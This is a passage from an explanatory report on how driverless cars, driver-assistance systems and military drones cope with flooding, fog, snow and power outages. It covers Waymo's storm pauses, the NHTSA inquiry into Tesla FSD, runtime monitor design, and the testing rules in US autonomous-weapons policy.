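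The restrictions reduce how often a car meets deep water on a fast road, but they depend on someone predicting where the water will be. Fixing how the car responds to floodwater takes longer. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Waymo appears not to have filed one by the beginning of December. For a separate recall, over cars that entered freeway construction zones, Waymo did describe a remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which is software that recognises the zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. The flood remedy may have taken longer partly because the surface of a flood may show nothing about its depth, whereas construction zones usually have cones and signs that a learned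 component can be trained to recognise.

### Atlanta, before the first alert

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio accident, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Midtown Atlanta during a storm. Waymo told CBS News that the storm developed rapidly and that the car got stuck before the NWS had issued any warning or advisory. At least one other Waymo car ran into trouble in the same storm, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). AccuWeather reports that a local reporter, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a car that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded.

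An operator that pauses service only after an alert will be late whenever flooding starts first. If alerts come before the first flooded street in 80% of storms, the operator will be late in at least one storm in five, however quickly it reacts. To do better, it needs its own trigger, such as a limit on rainfall over the past ten minutes near streets known to flood. A lower limit gives more notice but also stops service for more harmless showers.

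The recall restrictions may not have covered the streets where these cars got stuck. Waymo said in a statement in the trade publication TTNews that it had restricted its cars' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur. A car on a slower city street is less likely to lose control when it enters water, but the water can be just as deep.

Waymo stopped service in Atlanta after the storm. On Friday 22 May it also paused in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because forecasters expected severe weather there. It paused in Nashville too, bringing the total to the six cities reported in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) on 25 May. Service resumed in some of the cities within days. During the same period, according to the Miami Herald, the company took its cars off freeways nationwide while it updated their software for construction zones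 and flooded roads. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

Waymo had hours of notice before its next serious flood, on 18 November, when 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, close to the average of 66 millimetres for the whole of November. It had been monitoring the storm, had reduced the number of cars on the road and was in contact with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It paused service at about 11 a.m., by which time the rain had overwhelmed storm drains and cars were stuck.

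Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five Waymo cars had stopped in flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, spent half an hour in a car at a flooded junction while other drivers honked, until Waymo's staff remotely moved it into the right-hand lane.

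Gutiérrez's car could still move, so water in the motor probably hadn't stopped it. Its software may have treated the water as impassable and found no way around it, which would be nearly the opposite of the mistake in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The two cases need different remedies, since more caution would have helped the car in San Antonio but would leave more cars standing in the road in San Francisco. Public accounts don't establish how many of the five cars were stopped by their software and how many broke down.

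In a common-cause failure like this one, staff who normally deal with breakdowns one at a time have several stuck cars to recover at once, while tow trucks and police are at their busiest. Sending out fewer cars reduces the expected number of stuck cars in proportion, but each car still on the road is as likely to get stuck as before. If Waymo had halved its fleet that morning, for instance, the full fleet might have had ten cars stuck instead of five.

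Waymo told riders in its app that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Both conditions matter, because water can stay in a street after the rain stops, and another band of rain can fill a street that has just drained. An operator can also reasonably set a stricter limit for restarting than for stopping. With a single limit, it could send the fleet out and recall it several times on a day of passing showers, and cars would be on the road each time the rain returned. Waymo's public statements don't include the rainfall rate or forecast probability it uses to stop or restart service.

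Service was still paused at 2:30 p.m. and resumed the next morning. Some cars drove to charging stations overnight without passengers, so pausing rides does not necessarily keep every car off the road.

### San Francisco, 23 November 2026

Five days after the flood, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. City officials had discussed the forecasts with the company for several days, and on Sunday 22 November both announced that the cars would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday. Waymo attributed the pause to "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories" in a post quoted in ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year.

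By Monday, forecasters expected less rain and wind than Mayor Lurie had first warned of. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported a forecast of moderate rain and gusts of 30 to 40 miles per hour. The steadiest rain was expected on Tuesday night, at low tide, and the highest tides, which slow the storm drains most, on Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. But Lurie warned that the tides could flood low-lying coastal areas even with little or no rain.

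If tides were the only hazard, an operator could close the streets near the shore for a few hours around each high tide. The effects of rain are much harder to map. Closing the waterfront would not have kept cars away from the corner of Oak and Cole or the junction where Gutiérrez was stuck, two of the places where cars had stopped the week before. Both are beside the Panhandle, a strip of park in the middle of the city.

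Waymo stopped service at least 36 hours before the heaviest rain was due, so people who relied on it could not use it on Monday, the day Lurie had asked residents to use for errands and holiday travel. Monday still carried some risk, because forecasters expected some flooding at high tide from that day on. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, the company promised to restore service gradually as the weather improved but did not name a date.

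### The value of an earlier pause

The benefit of pausing early depends on how long the operator needs to clear the streets. Suppose 300 cars are out, and after the order to stop they reach safe parking places at evenly spread times over the next 40 minutes. Suppose also that one car gets stuck for every 50 hours that cars spend driving in flooded conditions. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a delay adds up:

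| When the operator orders the pause | Hours driven in flooded conditions, all cars | Expected number of stuck cars |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes after flooding begins | 400 | 8 |
| When flooding begins | 100 | 2 |
| 20 minutes before | 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 minutes before | 0 | 0 |

In this example, four cars would get stuck if the operator halved its fleet but paused service an hour late, compared with two if it kept the whole fleet out and paused as soon as flooding began. On 18 November Waymo reduced its fleet, but some cars got stuck before it stopped the service.

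The operator needs only 40 minutes' notice if it knows when the flooding will start. Forecasts are rarely that exact, so it has to stop before the earliest likely time and give up rides while the streets are still dry. If each car earns $25 an hour, the fleet loses $7,500 for every hour it pauses early. If each stuck car costs $20,000 in recovery, repairs and harm to others, avoiding eight of them saves $160,000, enough to cover about 21 hours of lost earnings. If the chance of flooding is only 50%, the expected saving covers about 11 hours.

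On those figures, stopping 36 hours before the heaviest rain would be too early if Waymo's only aim were to keep cars from getting stuck in it. Waymo also had the earlier high tides to consider, and said it wanted to keep routes clear for first responders and emergency crews. Less than a week before, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Another morning of cars blocking flooded streets could have hurt the company much more than losing those rides did, though Waymo has not given this as a reason.

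An advance pause also leaves the operator with little evidence about whether it was necessary, because no cars get stuck whether the streets flood or stay dry. The operator could learn more by comparing the city's records of flooded streets with the routes its cars would normally have taken. It could then estimate how many cars would have met water and adjust its limits for the next storm.

### Arguments about blocked streets and lost rides

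Waymo presents its pauses as a choice to give up rides for safety. No injuries have been reported from the floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco, but that record is short. At least eight cars got stuck or were otherwise caught by the water, and eight cases without an injury are compatible with a true injury risk of up to 31% per case, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. At least two of the cars were empty, including the one that ended up in the creek, where the same decision by the software could have killed a passenger.

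Critics are also concerned about other road users. Bilal Mahmood, who represents the area around the Panhandle on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, notified the emergency services about the stranded cars on 18 November. Gutiérrez's car stayed where it was for half an hour, whereas a human driver who meets a flooded junction can usually reverse, turn round or at least respond to a police officer waving the car aside. The storm made an existing problem worse. City officials had complained about robotaxis stopping abruptly since before California approved Waymo's commercial service in the city in August 2023.

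Both positions support taking the cars off the road before a serious flood, and they differ mainly over the hours leading up to it. Waymo loses fares if it pauses early, but much of the harm from a late pause falls on the city as blocked streets, so the company has a reason to wait too long. Waymo announced the 23 November pause as its own choice, but its talks with the mayor beforehand gave the city a way to have that harm considered in the decision.

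### Other operators in Los Angeles

Waymo parked its cars during a storm in Los Angeles on 1 December and told riders it would return when the roads and the forecast improved, the Los Angeles Times reported in *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026). The same day, Serve Robotics, which runs hundreds of small delivery robots on pavements in 40 neighbourhoods, suspended all of them across the city. A delivery robot has no passengers and is much lighter than a car, but it can still get in the way of people trying to leave a flooded street.

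DoorDash, a delivery company that relies mainly on human couriers, paused service only in parts of the city. It stopped deliveries there at 5:30 p.m. on Monday and extended the pause until at least 9 a.m. on Wednesday in every area under an evacuation order or warning. Because the authorities set these boundaries, the company doesn't have to predict which streets will flood. The rule works less well for robotaxis, because a trip that begins outside an evacuation area may have to cross one, and a street can flood without an evacuation order.

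Uber kept its service running, capped its surge prices in the affected areas and offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from designated shelters. Each of its drivers could look at a flooded street and turn back, and the other cars in the fleet would not all repeat one driver's mistake. But the drivers were putting themselves at risk, while an empty robotaxi has no one inside who could be hurt. An operator that withdraws all its cars avoids stranding them in the flood but leaves other services to carry people who need to get away from the water.

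## When conditions change after the start

Clearing a fleet off the streets takes time, so a car that is already out when the weather worsens has to operate safely until it can park. It has to detect the change, determine whether conditions are still acceptable, slow down or take another route if that is enough, and otherwise reach a safe stop in time.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) arranges these steps as a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck's makers have to show that it correctly classifies each condition, such as road type or snowfall, uses those values to recognise when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), and responds with a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop. Weaknesses add up across the steps. If four independent steps each work 95% of the time, all four work only 81% of the time.

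### The time available

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) on a dry road needs 76 metres to stop if it starts braking after a half-second delay. If it enters fog in which it can detect obstacles only 40 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 45 miles per hour before it can stop within that distance.

Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the car takes 4.4 seconds and 108 metres to slow to that speed. If it first needs 3 seconds to confirm that it is in fog, it covers another 87 metres before braking. In total, it drives nearly 200 metres too fast for the distance it can see. Harder braking would shorten this distance but make a rear-end collision more likely. A warning from another car 300 metres ahead would let it slow down before reaching the fog.

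Slowing down is one of several responses between continuing as normal and stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict what the vehicle does before its performance becomes unsafe. According to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025), a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD has to switch to such a restricted mode or move to a minimal risk condition.

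### Monitors that measure the surroundings

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether conditions or performance are still acceptable. One kind measures environmental conditions such as rain rate, visibility and road friction, compares them with the limits in the ODD, and reports whether the vehicle is inside those limits, close to them or outside them. It can raise a false alarm or miss a departure from the ODD.

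Some of these inputs are hard to measure from a moving car. A car can estimate visibility from how far away its camera first detects mapped road signs, but only where there are signs. It can estimate friction from how much its wheels slip, but they hardly slip at a steady speed, even on ice, so it may not get a useful estimate until it brakes.

A sharp limit also causes trouble when conditions hover around it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives as examples a 250-millisecond limit on communication delay and a 90% limit on humidity. A vehicle operating near such values could leave its ODD and return many times without detecting it. If a fault occurred during one of those departures, whether the vehicle stopped safely could be a matter of luck. Setting a stricter limit for lifting a restriction than for imposing it (say, 6 millimetres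 of rain an hour instead of 10) prevents rapid switching, as it does when restarting a fleet after a storm, but it doesn't help if the rain sensor is wrong.

### Monitors that watch the learned component

A second kind of monitor checks whether the learned software is likely to be reliable on its current input. The simplest version responds when the software's confidence falls, but this is of limited use because a detector can be confident and wrong. Out-of-distribution detection instead compares the input with the training data.

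A common method uses the numbers, called features, that a neural network calculates from each picture. Engineers record the mean mᵢ and the standard deviation sᵢ of each feature over the training pictures. In a simple version, the distance of a new picture from the training data is:

D = √( Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the new picture. If a picture has two features, one 3 standard deviations from its mean and the other 4, then D is 5. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. It may raise one for a carnival float that the car can easily steer round, but not for a bank of fog if the fog's features resemble those of an empty road under a grey sky.

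Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then report its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. The other 5% of familiar pictures cause false alarms, or one every two seconds on average for a camera taking ten pictures a second. Requiring ten alarms in a row may not help much, because pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and whatever caused the first false alarm is likely to cause the next nine. The requirement also delays a genuine alarm by about a second, during which a vehicle at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres.

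Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if dangerous conditions were rare. Suppose that dangerous fog occurs on one trip in 1,000, and that a monitor detects it on 95% of those trips but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 trips, it would give 95 correct alarms, 999 false ones and 5 misses. If every alarm stopped the car, about ten stops would be unnecessary for each justified one. Engineers can reduce the number of unnecessary stops by using a sensitive threshold for slowing down, which does little harm when it is unnecessary, and a stricter one for stopping.

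Learned monitors also have limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural out-of-distribution detectors from its method because such a detector would need its own operational design domain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned monitor with readable rules, so an engineer can question any that look strange. The rules use fuzzy logic, which works with graded terms such as "fairly dark", to describe the conditions in which an object detector is reliable. Because they are learned from a training dataset, they are least trustworthy in weather that the dataset lacks.

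### Failing in the same fog

A monitor that uses the same camera as the driving software can lose the information it needs when the software does. If it was trained on the same images, it may also fail in the same conditions.

A monitor's average miss rate can hide how often it misses fog on the trips when the driving software fails. For example, the software might lose sight of the vehicle ahead on 50 of 1,000 foggy trips. If the monitor recognises the fog on 950 of the 1,000 trips, its miss rate is 5%. If its misses were independent of the software's failures, two or three of the 50 dangerous trips would go without a warning. But if the thickest fog causes both to fail, 30 of the monitor's 50 misses might fall on those trips. Its overall miss rate would still be 5%, but it would give no warning on 60% of the dangerous trips. A test of a monitor therefore has to report its miss rate when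 the driving software fails, as well as its overall miss rate.

Adding a second sensor of a different type helps because it is less likely to fail at the same time as the first. In fog, for example, if radar detects an object where the camera shows an empty road, the camera's picture may be unreliable. Both sensors can still fail from the same cause, such as wet snow covering them.

### A correct measurement against a wrong limit

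If an operational design domain (ODD) requires at least 100 metres of visibility and fog cuts it to 80, an accurate environment monitor detects that the vehicle has left its ODD, and the vehicle can respond. An error in the ODD itself is harder to detect. If the software already fails at 150 metres, the monitor can measure the visibility perfectly and still show that the vehicle is within its ODD.

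The two problems need different remedies. A vehicle that has left its ODD has to slow down, stop or go back. If the ODD itself has a wrong limit, that limit has to change for every vehicle, including those in good weather, because each will eventually meet the same conditions. Waymo made this kind of correction following its recall over a car that entered floodwater in San Antonio, when it excluded roads where its cars had previously been allowed to drive.

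*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of monitors for aircraft that land using cameras, explains why such errors are likely. Engineers can state limits on position, speed or weather, but these don't necessarily match the range of images that the learned component can handle. Developers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify that range. An out-of-distribution monitor may catch some mismatches. If it often raises alarms inside the stated limits, the limits, the monitor or both could be wrong.

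### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so it ultimately depends on a person to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes of Teslas that had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. CBS News reported that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

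By the end of the investigation's first phase, on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert just before a crash is almost useless, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 65 miles per hour travels 44 metres before braking.

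Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Its analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the count may be too low.

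NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The agency estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. It is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one, but has not yet concluded that either is defective.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver. It requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had led to more misses. Finally, it asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The reason for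 that change matters because a quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false but is easier to overlook when it is real.

NHTSA also quoted a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether it was accurate. Taken literally, the claim describes an ODD with no weather limit, so fog could not take a car outside it. Drivers who believe the claim have little reason to watch more closely as visibility falls.

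Even complete answers may not give a failure rate for fog, because NHTSA requested monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. In its letter, NHTSA also limits reduced visibility to conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness, so the investigation may reveal little about driving on a wet night.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on crash records and needless braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still described the case as an engineering analysis and listed no resulting recall in its timeline.

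### The San Francisco power outage

A driverless car has no driver to alert, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, by itself. The usual example is parking off the traffic lane, but SAE International's definition also allows a stop in the lane, depending on what the vehicle can still do. A car stopped in a lane is unlikely to hit anything, but it can block the road or cause someone else to crash.

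On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. Mayor Lurie said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles, and that he had called the company's chief executive to have the cars taken off the road.

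Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for a remote worker to confirm their choice, and the outage produced so many requests at once that they backed up. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo did not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the share of crossings that went wrong is unknown.

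A queue like this can grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. If a team can answer 20 requests a minute and receives 25, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. If new software then halves the requests to 12.5 a minute, the team will still need about 13 minutes to clear the backlog. Asking for confirmation may make each crossing safer when few cars ask, but it can leave a hundred cars stopped in junctions when a whole city loses power.

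In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the jams exposed a gap in SAE's standard. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum that a stop must meet to qualify. Under the standard, Level 4 systems reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while Level 3 systems rely on a person as a backup. If a Waymo car simply pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for remote assistance, Smith considers Level 3 arguably the better classification.

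Smith also suggested three possible causes, which he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, the cars might have rejected every option that the remote staff offered, or Waymo might have handled an overload of requests badly. Axios cited experts who suspected the wireless links. Waymo's explanation, published on 23 December, supports an overload but doesn't show that poor management made the delays worse. Smith had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may help a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting for an answer.

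Waymo replied to the general criticism, not to Smith specifically. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its present scale. It would also give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it would revise its emergency procedures. Fewer requests would shorten the queue, but Waymo didn't say what a car should do if no answer arrives, so Smith's main question remains open.

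### Stopping a car, a drone and a vessel

A car's brakes can hold it in one place without using energy, whereas a drone or a vessel may have to keep working to stay still:

| | Car | Drone with rotors | Vessel in a current |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the motors stop | Rolls to a halt or brakes | Falls | Drifts |
| To hold position | Brakes | Continuous power, and an airspeed at least equal to the wind | An anchor, or thrust against the current |
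| Main danger while stopped | Traffic | A flat battery | Running aground or hitting another vessel |

For the car, the danger depends on where it stops. If it halts in a freeway lane in fog, a driver approaching from behind at 65 miles per hour who first sees it from 40 metres away will hit it before starting to brake, assuming the same 1.5-second reaction time. Continuing slowly to the next exit may be safer, provided the car can still see far enough to stop at its reduced speed. On a long bridge without a shoulder there may be nowhere safe to stop, so the car has to decide before it reaches the bridge.

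A drone can hover while its monitor gathers more evidence, but only briefly, because hovering drains the battery it needs to respond. Suppose a drone has 12 minutes of power left and is 6 kilometres from home. With an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a headwind of 5, it needs 10 minutes to get back, so it can hover for two minutes while its software or operator decides what to do. After that it has to land somewhere else, which may be impossible over water and dangerous over a crowd.

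A vessel that cuts its engine in a current of 1 metre per second will reach rocks 600 metres downstream in 10 minutes. It can drop an anchor if the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds the anchor well. Otherwise it has to push against the current, and the power this takes rises roughly with the cube of the current's speed. A battery that could hold the vessel in place for eight hours would last only one hour if the current doubled, as a tidal current can between slack water and mid-tide. The vessel may do better to head for sheltered water while it still has the power to get there, but a vessel under an ice shelf does not have even that option.

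## War and emergencies, where waiting is costly

A robotaxi company that parks its cars during a storm loses fares, but an army that can't use its drones in fog may lose a town, and a rescue team that waits for clear weather may arrive too late. When waiting does that much harm, the cost-loss rule favours deploying in conditions that a taxi operator would avoid. In war, an opponent can also read the same forecast and attack when the other side's machines work worst.

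### Fog at Pokrovsk

In late 2025, Ukraine had too few soldiers to guard all of its 1,200-kilometre front line, so drone teams covered the gaps (The Irish Times, 2025). That November, thick fog settled over Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region. A Ukrainian drone pilot told the BBC that the fog had blocked aerial reconnaissance for several days (*Fog helps Russian forces push deeper into key Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk*). Russian forces had sent in a column of vehicles, which drones would normally have destroyed at once.

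Ukraine's 7th Corps said 300 Russian troops were in Pokrovsk on 11 November, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Under heavy fog, Russia presses into Pokrovsk*. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, described similar tactics near Hulyaipole, where small groups advanced on foot or by motorcycle in weather that kept Ukrainian drones from flying.

The fog mattered so much because Ukraine was using drones in place of infantry. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025) reports that infantry can fight in low visibility, but Ukraine had too few to hold its positions when the drones failed. More soldiers would have been a backup with different weaknesses from the drones, as radar is for a camera.

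Some drones still worked in fog, and the fog helped both sides. The BBC pilot's unit also claimed to have used drones to halt an armoured column in thick fog, according to Censor.NET's *Drones from "Dovbush’s Hornets" thwarted Russian armoured breakthrough in fog near Pokrovsk*. In UNIAN's *Туман усилил активность врага под Покровском*, a Ukrainian mortar commander said his side used fog to bring in ammunition and evacuate people. Most of these claims come from soldiers in the fighting, and Russia had a much larger force, so the claims can't show how much of Russia's advance was due to the weather.

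### When the opponent chooses the weather

A detection rate averaged over typical weather is a poor guide to how well drones will do against an enemy who chooses when to move. Suppose that drones spot 90% of vehicle columns on clear days and 30% in fog, and that a fifth of days are foggy. If columns moved on random days, the drones would spot 78% of them. If the enemy moved only in fog, the drones would spot 30%.

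Defenders get some warning of an attack in fog, because the enemy has only a few foggy days to choose from. Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry simple daylight cameras, and drones with thermal cameras are rarer and more expensive, the journalist David Axe explains in *The Winter Fog Has Arrived. Expect Russian Tanks*. A commander can save the thermal drones for foggy days. When Russian armour attacked in fog on 13 November 2026, the Ukrainians had suitable drones ready, according to Axe's *The Russians Attacked Under Fog*.

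Axe's *Росіяни втратили головну перевагу на фронті* describes a column of three tanks, three infantry fighting vehicles and more than ten lighter vehicles that set out towards the village of Hruzke. One open-source mapper estimated that fog had halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights. A Ukrainian regiment still hit ten vehicles using Dart drones with thermal cameras, which it usually saves for attacks on supply convoys further back. But the fog had hidden the column long enough for its infantry to dismount.

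Thermal cameras see through haze and thin fog better than ordinary cameras because they record infrared radiation with a wavelength roughly 20 times that of visible light. Thick fog with large droplets blocks this radiation too, so Axe's statement that thermal cameras see through fog is only partly true. Fog was also rarer in autumn 2026, so better cameras were not the only reason the Russians had less success. There had been seven foggy days by the time of Axe's account, compared with more than ten in November and December 2025.

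The reports from Pokrovsk are mainly about fog. Strong wind and cold limit small military drones as they do civilian ones, by using up airspeed and battery. Bare winter ground can help drones, because leafless trees hide less from an overhead camera and warm bodies stand out against cold soil. UNIAN reports that Russian soldiers wore white camouflage and what were probably cloaks that hide body heat.

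All this evidence concerns drones that people fly remotely. A pilot whose screen turns grey knows that the camera is no longer useful, but a weapon that finds its own targets needs software to detect the problem, and a learned detector can assign high confidence to wrong results. The evidence from Pokrovsk therefore shows how fog affects cameras and an army that depends on them, but not how often a self-guiding weapon would attack the wrong target.

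### A target recogniser in snow

Snow can make image-recognition software much less accurate. Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects such as tanks in images. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow.

These figures date from 2024, and newer software may do better. The report gives no figure for how well soldiers recognize tanks in snow, so part of the drop may have come from snow hiding the tanks from any observer. The rest may come from gaps in the training data, as with the object detectors trained only on clear-day pictures. For terrain, the best documented case is still the Ingenuity helicopter's crash over bare sand, which was a failure of navigation, not recognition.

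Missed tanks are a risk to the mission, but the risk to bystanders comes from civilian vehicles that the software labels as tanks, and Maven's figures don't include those. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks, and a road carries 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the recogniser finds 60% of the tanks, it reports 6 real tanks and 10 false ones. If snow cuts the 60% to 30%, it reports 3 real tanks and the same 10 false ones, so the share of false reports rises from 63% to 77%. Snow might also raise or lower the 1%.

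### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the update as an effort to keep pace with the technology. It was due by 3 September, so the 2023 requirements may have changed.

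Under the 2023 text, testing must show that both kinds of weapon work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary could well wait for fog. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and environmental limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing, much as a driverless car must stop when it is outside its operational design domain (ODD).

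Developers have to test again after changing the software, and the armed services have to monitor whether a change in the operating environment calls for more tests. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment differs substantially from the one officials approved. A weapon approved for desert use might therefore need one before being used in an eastern European winter. But the directive doesn't list weather or seasons, or set a pass mark for the tests, so a lot depends on which conditions testers consider realistic.

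It also says that reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

In cases of urgent military need, four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate requirement for realistic testing, or the duties of senior officials to oversee and evaluate that testing, so a weapon fielded in a hurry should still have been tested. But the waiver can remove the reviewers' check, before fielding, that the tests covered realistic conditions. Some weapons avoid the review without a waiver. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously.

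Practice may also fall short of policy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

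Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might endanger American troops, including through friendly fire. Fog increases the risk of friendly fire when the two sides are close together. UNIAN reported that Ukrainian and Russian positions in northern Pokrovsk were mixed in places.

### Limits on where and when

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position is based on the fact that a person who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, the duration and area of use,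 and the situations of use, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present.

Limiting the time and area of a weapon's search reduces how much the surroundings can change after a commander's decision. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes operates in roughly the weather and traffic that its commander has just seen. If it searches 20 square kilometres for six hours, fog may form, night may fall or a school may let out its pupils before the search ends.

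Opponents of such rules argue that they could lead to more deaths. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the US government said that automated targeting could make strikes on military targets more accurate and less risky for civilians. A revised US targeting doctrine, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warned that UN negotiations might lose touch with "on-the-ground realities".

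The fighting in Pokrovsk partly supports the opponents. If a rule barred autonomous weapons in fog, an enemy would know when to attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would also rule out using these weapons against soldiers who infiltrate on foot, the tactic that fog most encouraged. Its proposed limits on where the weapons can be used would have been less of an obstacle. The mortar commander said that no civilians remained in the northern part of the city, so a rule confining autonomous weapons to areas without civilians could have allowed strikes on vehicles there, even in fog. The accuracy argument also depends on conditions, because software that is more accurate than a soldier on a clear day may be less accurate in snow. Supporters would have to show an advantage in both.

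### A hurricane and a flooded town

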